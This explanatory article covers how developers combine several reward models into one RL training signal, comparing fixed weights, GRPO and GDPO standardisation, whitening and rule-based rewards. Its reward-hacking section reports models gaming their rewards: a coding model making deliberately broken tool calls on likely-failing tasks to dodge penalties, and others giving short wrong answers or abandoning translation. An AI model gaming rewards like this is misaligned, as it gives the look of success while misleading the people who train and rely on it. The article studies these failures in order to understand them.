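# Combining several reward models into one training signal: fixed weights, changing weights and feedback from the environment

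## What reward models are and how their scores are combined

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For a language model, the scores often come from a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers want responses to be helpful, safe, correct and readable. Many therefore train against several reward models and have to combine the scores into the single number that the training algorithm needs. They usually multiply each score by a hand-picked constant and add the results.

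### Training a reward model on comparisons

Reward models are trained mostly on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The annotator can be a person or a language model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early assistant for which people supplied the helpfulness labels and a language model supplied the harmlessness labels.

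To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It treats each response as having a hidden strength r, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Its training minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

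loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point below, the loss is 1.31, and the training step corrects the scores by a larger amount. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores, such as when it shows that a response would probably be preferred to one with a score of 3.

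### From a score to a training update

The policy is the model in training, seen as something that produces each possible response with a certain probability. In each round the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters. Lambert reduces this family of algorithms to one expression:

change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(response | prompt)

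Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more likely. Ψ measures how good the response was. A positive Ψ makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. Developers usually also keep a frozen copy of the starting model and subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from it.

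The raw score is a poor choice for Ψ, because if all scores happen to be positive, every response gets a push upwards, the bad ones included. Most algorithms use the advantage instead: how much better the response did than the policy usually does on that prompt. The older standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains an additional large model to estimate that usual level. The Chinese company DeepSeek removed the additional model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy writes a whole group of responses to one prompt (64 of them in DeepSeek's experiments), and each response is measured against the rest of its group:

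advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

For example, a user asks a coding assistant for a script that deletes old log files, and the policy writes four scripts, A to D. A reward model for helpfulness gives them 1, 2, 2 and 5. The mean is 2.5, and subtracting it leaves −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 2.5. The standard deviation of the four scores is 1.5, and dividing by it gives advantages of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The update makes script D more likely and the other three less likely, A most of all.

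Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small differences between scores. Scores of 2.01, 2.02, 2.02 and 2.05 would have produced exactly the same advantages, although the reward model rated the scripts almost equally. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists this effect among GRPO's distortions. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but skips the division. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), subtracting the mean does not change the objective, but the treatment of the standard deviation does.

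### Adding several scores

With n reward models, the fixed weighted sum is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where r₁ to rₙ are the scores of one response and w₁ to wₙ are constants that someone chose before training. Other names for it are static weighted fusion and linear scalarization. R then takes the place of the single score, and the rest of the algorithm stays as it was.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives such a sum for a chat model, with terms for helpfulness, safety and format. The safety term gets double weight because harmful content is much worse than a mediocre answer. That is a sensible reason to give safety more weight than helpfulness, but it doesn't show that the weight should be double. Suppose the coding assistant also has a safety reward model, and the developers copy that ratio. Script D runs with administrator rights and deletes files without asking, while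 script C lists the files and waits for the user to confirm.

| Script | Helpfulness | Safety | Helpfulness + 2 × safety | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.82 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 8 | 1.63 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5 | −0.82 |

Script D has gone from clear winner to joint last, and training now favours C. With a safety weight of 1, C and D would tie at 5 points, and with any lower weight D would win again. The weight determines which script the policy learns to write, even though the two scores have no common unit. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the reward signals it chooses and their relative weighting shape how the finished model behaves.

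Developers often have several scores because they have several objectives. For its model R1, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled "safe" or "unsafe" (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Other scores come from rules that a short program can check. DeepSeek rewarded an earlier model, R1-Zero, equally for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. It later added a reward for the share of words in the target language. Kimi k1.5, an example given by Shen and colleagues, adds a length reward with its own explicit weight. Some teams also train several copies of one reward model and average them to reduce error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical justification for this practice.

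A formula may add several rewards together even when no response receives all of them. DeepSeek's formula for R1 adds a general reward to the others, but each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness data or the safety data, and only the matching reward model scores the response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) similarly paired each reward model with its own set of prompts, using weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Such weights divide the training effort between tasks, whereas the sum in the table trades helpfulness against safety within a single answer, so evidence about one arrangement may not apply to the other.

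### Feedback from the environment

In most reinforcement learning outside language models, the reward comes from an environment, such as a game's score or whether a robot reaches its target or falls over. In training on human preferences, Lambert explains, a reward model takes the environment's place. It scores only the text of a response, not what happens when somebody uses it. For the coding assistant, a computer can easily check what happens by running the four scripts. Suppose B and D delete the right files, while A crashes on any file name with a space in it, and so does C, which the weighted sum ranked first.

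Environment feedback is any signal from what happens after the model acts. The easiest kind to obtain comes from a verifier, a program that returns pass or fail. A verifier compares the final answer with a known one for mathematics and runs a set of tests for code, as DeepSeek did for R1. Shen and colleagues describe verifiers as precise within their domain and brittle outside it. A reward that depends only on the final result of a task is called an outcome reward.

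Measuring success in a longer task, in a real or simulated environment, tests more than a single answer. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer largely in simulated coding environments, where the model reads files, runs commands and edits a project. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues consider the user the hardest part to simulate, much harder than the computer.

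Rewards can also come directly from the behaviour of real users. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor does this for the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. The policy therefore learns when to show nothing, without a separate model to predict acceptance. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

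Cursor can do this because it handles over 400 million requests a day and users accept or reject almost every suggestion. Chatbots get feedback much less often. Han and colleagues used the heart emoji that users of Meta's assistant can attach to a message, but only about one message in a thousand received one. Training requires a score for every response the policy writes, including those no user will see. The team therefore trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance of a heart, and used its predictions as the reward. Across ten versions of the assistant, the average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave.

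User reactions to chatbots usually reach training by this indirect route, which makes the distinction between a learned reward model and feedback from the environment less clear. The data come from real events, but the score used to update the model is still a prediction and can be wrong. A direct signal like Cursor's records what users did, but it can also be misleading, because a user can accept a bad edit.

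### Reward hacking

All of these signals are open to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. The reward used in training is the proxy, and the reward the designers care about is the true reward. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. They proved that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) applies this idea to code by counting a solution as a hack if it scores high on the tests used in training and low on a better set of tests held back from training. When training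 Composer, Cursor at first threw away examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was never penalized for them. A sum of rewards can also be hackable even when each reward is sound. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, rewarded a small model equally for correct answers and for short ones. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, it answered "1" with no working, which is short but wrong (the correct answer is 4).

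### Four views on the weights

Li and colleagues describe combining rewards as an engineering choice that each project currently tunes for itself, assuming that some setting will work. Researchers and developers hold four views on how rewards should be combined. Some keep the weights fixed and focus on choosing them well, since constants are simple, need little computation and are easy to reproduce. Others change the weights during training to give more of each update to objectives that lag behind or still have room to improve. A third group replaces weights with limits and conditions, so that helpfulness, for instance, adds nothing to the reward until safety reaches a threshold. The fourth view is that measured outcomes, such as whether a script ran and whether the user kept it, should correct the reward models' signal.

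## Why hand-set weights can be arbitrary

In the coding-assistant example, the safety weight determined which script the policy learned to write. A weight of 2 doubles the safety reward model's scores, but it doesn't necessarily make safety matter twice as much in training, as a developer might assume. The scores' influence also depends on how widely they vary, how far they overlap with the other scores and how easily the policy can raise them.

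### Scores have no common unit

Only differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. It can even vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the training loss, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. GRPO removes these offsets when it subtracts the group mean. The size of the unit is a harder problem because subtracting the mean does not change it.

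A gap of 1 always represents a 73% preference because the Bradley-Terry model assumes a fixed level of noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model, in which the probability of a preference is σ(gap / s) and s measures how noisy the judgements are. Bradley-Terry sets s to 1, so scores are measured in units of annotator noise. The best-fitting gap is 2.9 points if 95% of annotators prefer one response, and 0.4 if 60% do. Annotators may agree almost unanimously on which reply is more polite but split over which of two medical answers is safer. The politeness scores will then be further apart than the safety scores, although few developers would consider politeness more important.

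Longer training can also stretch the scale of a reward model's scores without changing which response ranks higher. When annotators always agree about a certain kind of pair, the loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. As a result, two reward models that agree on every ranking can still need different weights.

Comparisons also give no information about the relative value of items that no annotator compared. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, which provides no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety have the same problem, because no annotator made the value judgement of how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth.

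Suppose response A scores 6 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while response B scores 2 and 0.9. Across many responses, the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 4, and the safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer gives each reward a weight of 0.5.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw scores | 6 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| B, raw scores | 2 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
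| A, divided by spread | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| B, divided by spread | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.15 |

With equal weights, A wins on the raw scores and B wins on the rescaled ones. Dividing by the spreads has the same effect as keeping the raw scores and using weights of 0.125 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. On the raw scores, B wins only if the safety weight is more than 5.7 times the helpfulness weight. If the developer later retrains the helpfulness model and its scores have half the spread, the trade-off changes even though the weights stay at 0.5.

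### The reward with the widest spread dominates

GRPO applied to a weighted sum has the same problem. Write each score as its group mean plus its standard deviation σ times a standardised score z. Subtracting the group mean from the sum then leaves

R − mean(R) = w₁σ₁z₁ + w₂σ₂z₂ + … + wₙσₙzₙ

Each reward's effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by its spread. GRPO divides the weighted sum of the rewards by a single number, so their proportions stay the same. Developers often simply add the rewards, in which case the spreads alone act as the weights, as Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan observe in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*.

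*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of their sum. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

Ichihara and colleagues also showed this in translation from English to Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other how easy the Japanese was to read, and the readability scores varied more. With GRPO, the small model Llama 3.2 3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time. When they standardised each reward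 before adding them together, the figure rose to 68.8%. Two other small models improved under plain GRPO, though by less than with standardised rewards.

### Standardising each reward first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA proposed nearly the same remedy in *GDPO*, but to fix a different defect. Suppose the policy writes two responses to a prompt, and two reward models each score every response 0 or 1. Each response's total is 0, 1 or 2, so there are six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order. GRPO turns these six pairs into only two distinct sets of advantages.

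| Totals of the two responses | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |

With two responses, the standard deviation is always proportional to the gap between the totals, so dividing by it cancels the size of the gap. If one response earns nothing, the other is reinforced equally whether it earns one reward or both.

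GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) standardises each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by the weights and adds them. It then standardises these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. Ichihara and colleagues had already published the separate standardisation, but GDPO added the batch step, without which some of NVIDIA's training runs failed to converge.

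Standardising each reward separately means that two responses with the same weighted total can receive different advantages. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, counts this as a benefit because the update retains more detail. Some distinctions are still lost. If one of two responses earns only the first reward and the other earns only the second, their standardised scores cancel and both advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages when two responses earn only one reward and a third earns only the other, but with equal weights the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and also cancel.

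Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba to call software tools. One reward was 0 or 1 for correct format, and the other ranged from −3 to 3 for correct calls. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO scored 1.7 percentage points higher than GRPO in accuracy and 0.6 higher in format. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which does distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. That version reached 29.3% accuracy but scored 0% for correct format.

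The second experiment rewarded models equally for solving competition mathematics problems and for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). These are the results on AIME, a difficult American school competition:

| Model | Accuracy: before, GRPO, GDPO | Answers over the limit: before, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
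| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but all three models solved fewer AIME problems than before training. Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. GDPO had fewer answers over the length limit in all fifteen. On the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 of the 500 training steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

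In a third experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write code. With rewards for passing tests and for short correct answers, the model passed more tests when trained with GDPO than with GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When they added a reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were almost the same, but fewer of GDPO's programs failed to run (18.8% against 20.3% on the Apps benchmark, for example).

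Other groups' mixed results with GDPO show that a better-balanced training signal does not guarantee a more accurate model. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report about 2% higher accuracy on average with GDPO than with GRPO for a model that answers questions about images. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a different tool-calling task. With three or four rewards, GDPO earned more reward than GRPO in training. On held-out prompts, it was more accurate with three rewards (0.446 against 0.397), but GRPO was level or slightly ahead with two and four.

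### Lowering the weight on an easy reward

With the spreads equalised, a developer might expect the weights to determine how much each reward counts. Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B by keeping the correctness weight at 1 and lowering the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25. They then repeated the test with a conditional length reward, which is given only if the answer is short enough and correct. The table shows the share of AIME answers over the length limit.

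| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the plain reward, halving the weight had little effect. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference, but the model still kept at least 95% of its answers within the limit, compared with 14% before training. Accuracy was somewhat more responsive under GRPO, rising from 50.2% to 52.1% at half weight and 53.3% at quarter weight.

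Liu and colleagues argue that this happens because stopping early is far easier than solving a competition problem. In their training curves for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Once almost every answer is short enough, the length reward is the same for every answer in most groups, so it adds nothing to the advantage in those groups, whatever its weight.

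With the conditional reward, a correct short answer earns 2 points at full weight, a correct long one earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0, however short it is. This raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, above the 55.4% of the model before training, and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. It also led to more overlong answers, as the table shows. Liu and colleagues found that weights worked more predictably with the conditional reward. This is clearest for GRPO, where each cut in the weight produced more long answers. For GDPO, nearly all of the change on AIME came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75.

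### A unit that changes during training

Standardisation replaces the reward model's unit with another unit, the spread of scores among the current policy's responses. Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO in effect changes each reward's hand-set weight from w to w / σ(x), where σ(x) is the standard deviation of that reward's scores on prompt x. The effective weight therefore varies from prompt to prompt.

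Suppose the coding assistant writes four scripts for deleting files, with safety scores between 0 and 3, and then four scripts for formatting a date, with safety scores between 2.97 and 3. Standardisation gives both sets the same spread. A trivial difference between harmless date scripts can then count as much as the difference between asking before deletion and deleting without warning. If the safety scores were already in meaningful units, the raw sum would have been better. Olaleye and colleagues note that GRPO follows the stated weights when developers intend them to apply to the raw rewards.

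The spread also shifts as the policy improves. *PAPO* (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of samples with zero advantage, which occurs when the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, rose from about 40% to 69% during training. As the policy masters a reward of this kind, the other rewards in the sum determine more of the update.

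Learned reward models rarely give exactly equal scores, so their influence doesn't disappear in the same way. Instead, standardisation enlarges the small differences between their scores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generation, calls the result "illusory advantage". When a reward model rates several images almost equally, dividing by the tiny spread turns its errors into large updates, and the policy learns to exploit those errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of AI agents, proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower limit inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the random error in the scores stays the same, halving their standard deviation quadruples that limit.

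GDPO can have this problem with each reward separately. In the tool-calling task of Olaleye and colleagues, the length reward for acceptable answers varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76. When all four answers to a prompt were acceptable, the format reward was constant and dropped out, while GDPO scaled the small differences in the length reward up to the same size as large ones. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that GDPO may have spent part of its training on such noise, though they did not test this explanation. Rewards that can only be 0 or 1 are much less affected, because their standard deviation in a group of four is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless it is zero.

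Bai and colleagues also point out that standardisation handles skewed scores poorly. If only one of 16 responses passes a test, for instance, it gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26, so half of the total signal comes from one response. They replace standardisation with a method that uses the order of the scores and compresses large gaps.

Wang and colleagues proposed a way to give scores a common meaning that does not change with the policy. They compare every response with a fixed reference response for the same prompt and use

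u = log σ(r − r_reference)

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that an annotator would prefer the response to the reference. If judgements about different qualities are independent, adding these logarithms gives the log-probability that a response beats the reference on all of them. Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of helpfulness and harmlessness with one that has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. Adding raw Bradley-Terry scores rates the two equally, but with the transformed scores, the policy favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

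In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training a small Google language model with transformed scores improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than training it with raw scores, at every strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers still have to choose the reference. The experiments used variations of "I can't answer that" for harmlessness, and for helpfulness a score that about 15% of the starting model's responses exceeded. A stricter reference for one quality would have shifted the balance, as a new weight would. But a reference is easier to explain and check than a weight of 0.5, because it specifies how good a response has to be.

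### Counting the same thing twice

Rewards can overlap even when their spreads are equal. In the earlier comparison, B won by 1.15 to 0.95 once the rewards were divided by their spreads. Suppose the developer adds a second helpfulness reward model, trained on similar data, which agrees completely with the first and also gets a weight of 0.5. This unintentionally doubles the weight on helpfulness, adding 0.75 to A's score and 0.25 to B's, so A now wins by 1.70 to 1.40.

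Partial overlap has a smaller effect of the same kind. For standardised rewards, Olaleye and colleagues write the covariance between one reward and the weighted sum as

influence of reward k = wₖ + the sum of wⱼρⱼₖ over all other rewards j

where ρⱼₖ is the correlation between rewards j and k. Two helpfulness models with a correlation of 0.9, added to an unrelated safety model with all weights at 1, have an influence of 1.9 each, while safety has 1. Negative correlations reduce influence, and can cancel a reward altogether.

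Such overlap is common, and conditional rewards create it. In the tool-calling runs of Olaleye and colleagues, the rewards for format, length and structure were zero unless accuracy was above zero, so all the rewards rose and fell together. When each reward was standardised over the whole batch, this shared movement accounted for 34% of the variance of the weighted sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. This is a distortion if the developer meant a weight of 0.3 on length, for example, to apply only to what length adds beyond accuracy.

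Whitening, a standard statistical technique, converts correlated scores into uncorrelated ones before the weights apply, but it can reverse one of two nearly identical rewards. Olaleye and colleagues prove that for two rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, whitening makes the smaller weight negative once the correlation exceeds 2ab / (a² + b²). With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01, so the policy earns more by scoring worse on the second reward.

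This happened when they trained a model on school mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for correct answers in the right format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy kept rising. In tool calling with three or four rewards, combining whitening with batch-wide standardisation earned more training reward than GDPO, but accuracy on new prompts was the same or lower. Olaleye and colleagues advise developers to merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them unwhitened. They did not test whether learned reward models trained on overlapping data correlate strongly enough to cause a reversal.

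Bai and colleagues combined whitening with their order-based method. On a small model, the combination scored 83.6% on a test of following instructions, compared with 78.6% for GDPO and 76.5% for GRPO. Each component alone scored between 81% and 82%. But the creative writing score fell from 30.1 before training to 26.1 with GRPO, 24.0 with GDPO and 21.5 with the combined method. On Meituan's much larger LongCat-Flash model, the method scored 89.0% in creative writing, compared with 82.5% for GRPO. That comparison did not include GDPO, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing overlap.

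### A 3:1:1 weighting that missed its target

Hand-set weights can also fail when every score runs from 0 to 1, so unclear units cannot be the whole explanation. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Three automated scores, none from a learned reward model, measured whether a diagram followed the rules of the notation, how simple it was to read, and how closely it matched a reference diagram. The researchers compared equal weights with 3:1:1 weightings that each favoured one score, and gave invalid diagrams −1.

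| Weighting | Llama 3.1 8B: rules, simplicity, match | Qwen 2.5 14B: rules, simplicity, match |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.926, 0.934, 0.594 | 0.888, 0.923, 0.567 |
| Triple weight on rules | 0.662, 0.884, 0.551 | 0.881, 0.930, 0.585 |
| Triple weight on simplicity | 0.871, 0.813, 0.593 | 0.812, 0.946, 0.592 |
| Triple weight on match | 0.801, 0.822, 0.564 | 0.816, 0.962, 0.548 |

For Llama, every 3:1:1 weighting lowered the score it was meant to raise. Favoring rules did the most harm, as the model came to produce similar, rule-breaking diagrams whatever the description. The averages cover only valid diagrams, and the model trained to favor match produced just 38 of these from 105 descriptions, compared with 102 under equal weights.

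Changing the weights had only part of the intended effect on Qwen. Extra weight on simplicity raised simplicity from 0.923 to 0.946 but lowered rule-following by 0.076. Extra weight on rules did not significantly change rule-following, and extra weight on match slightly lowered match while raising simplicity. Rombach and colleagues attribute this to simpler diagrams being easier to draw, since a policy can draw them without learning anything about the notation or the process. This resembles the result with the length reward in GDPO, where the policy also optimized the easiest objective first. Rombach and colleagues add that the heavier weight may leave too little variation in a group of four diagrams to give a stable signal.

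The study trained each configuration once, but one comparison shows how much results can differ when the weights stay the same. Rombach and colleagues implemented the equal weighting in two mathematically equivalent programs to check whether the implementation made a difference. On Llama, rule-following was 0.926 with one program and 0.869 with the other. On Qwen, the match scores differed by 0.017, about as much as the drop that followed extra weight on match. Llama's fall to 0.662 is far too large to attribute to this kind of variation, but several of the smaller effects are not.

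The results also don't show that equal weights are a safe default. The runs in the table started from models that had first learned from example diagrams, and in those runs extra weight on match harmed Llama. But when Rombach and colleagues skipped the example diagrams and trained the original Llama model directly, the same ratio beat equal weights on all three scores, including rule-following (0.867 against 0.664).

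## The case for keeping the weights fixed

The 3:1:1 weightings failed partly because nobody could predict the constants' effects. On the fixed-weight view, this is a reason to choose constants more carefully, but not a reason to change them during training.

The main argument is that a fixed sum defines one target. When the policy pays a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy for a reward R is

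π*(response | prompt) ∝ π_start(response | prompt) × exp(R / β)

With constant weights, the combined reward R is a single function, so the optimal policy π* is the same however training proceeds. Developers can write R down before training, repeat the run with another random seed and compare runs by their average reward. If the weights change during training, an average reward of 0.8 at step 100 measures something different from 0.8 at step 400, and the final policy may depend on the order of the changes.

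Standardising each reward separately, as GDPO does, weakens this argument, because the effective weights then vary even though the constants stay put.

### Five published constants

*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026), a tool-use recipe from IBM, is a current example of training towards an explicit target. It trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on tasks that need several software tools. The models practised on 20 working test services, such as a bank and a calendar, and five programs scored each attempt.

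| Reward | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether each call names a real tool, has the right parameters and runs | 0.5 |
| Coverage | Share of required steps completed in the right order | 0.5 |
| Tool names | Share of calls that use a tool from the reference solution | 0.2 |
| Efficiency | Penalty for calls beyond a budget | 0.15 |
| Argument values | Share of values that match the reference solution | 0.1 |

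Anyone can use these constants to calculate how much a mistake lowers the reward, and can see which constant to change if they disagree with how mistakes are weighted. A task that requires four calls has a budget of six. A model that makes nine calls is over budget by half, which lowers its reward by about 0.04 through the efficiency term. Missing one of four required steps lowers the reward by at least 0.125 through the coverage term, over three times as much.

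IBM's team kept the three smaller weights low to avoid suppressing exploration early in training. They saw no similar gains when the weight for argument values was much higher or lower than 0.1. They used the same constants for all four models and tuned only the learning rate. Every model improved on all three tool-use benchmarks, though the gains on BFCL Multi-Turn, which tests tool use over several turns of conversation, ranged from 0.1 to 10.2 percentage points.

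Abdelaziz and colleagues also retrained the 4-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out a different reward each time. Each removal lowered at least one benchmark score. Removing the efficiency penalty lowered the BFCL score by 4.0 points. Keeping the penalty but allowing no spare calls in the budget lowered it by 6.6 points, so the badly designed penalty did more harm than having none. But these runs compare each weight only with zero, so they can't show that 0.15 is better than 0.3.

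All five scores come from programs, so it is clear what a point means. This is not true of learned reward models, so developers who use them need another basis for choosing fixed weights. Researchers in multi-task learning have directly compared fixed weights with adaptive ones, but such a comparison is fair only if the fixed weights are well chosen.

### Fitting weights to rankings

Developers can choose weights by deciding which responses should win and then solving for weights that make them win. In the coding-assistant example, script B scored 2 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, while script D, which deletes files without asking, scored 5 and 0. If helpfulness has a weight of 1, the safety weight must be above 1.5 for B to beat D. If the developers also want script C, which scored 2 and 3, to beat a flat refusal, which scored 0 and 4, the safety weight must be below 2. The weight of 2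 that they had copied is therefore too high, because it would leave C and the refusal tied at 8 points.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, applied this idea at OpenAI. They started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a weighted sum of rule-based features:

R = r_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Most of the features φ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as that it contains a short apology or judgemental language. There were 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the assistant should comply, decline with empathy or refuse outright.

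To fit the weights, OpenAI generated sets of responses whose correct order followed from its written policy. For a request the assistant should refuse outright, a set might contain one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and one response with the forbidden content. The fitted weights make the total reward rank these responses correctly. Because the total includes the helpfulness score, the fit also puts the safety weights in that score's units, which solves the units problem for these two signals. The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grading model's instructions.

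The resulting policy scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a policy trained on human safety labels. The gain over no safety training was small, since a policy trained for helpfulness alone scored 95.8. The method also depends on a capable grader, because changing the weights cannot correct a feature that the grader judges wrongly. The smallest grading model judged the statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI says it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

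### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights are the same for every prompt, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call "too rigid" in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. For example, safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when a student asks for help with algebra.

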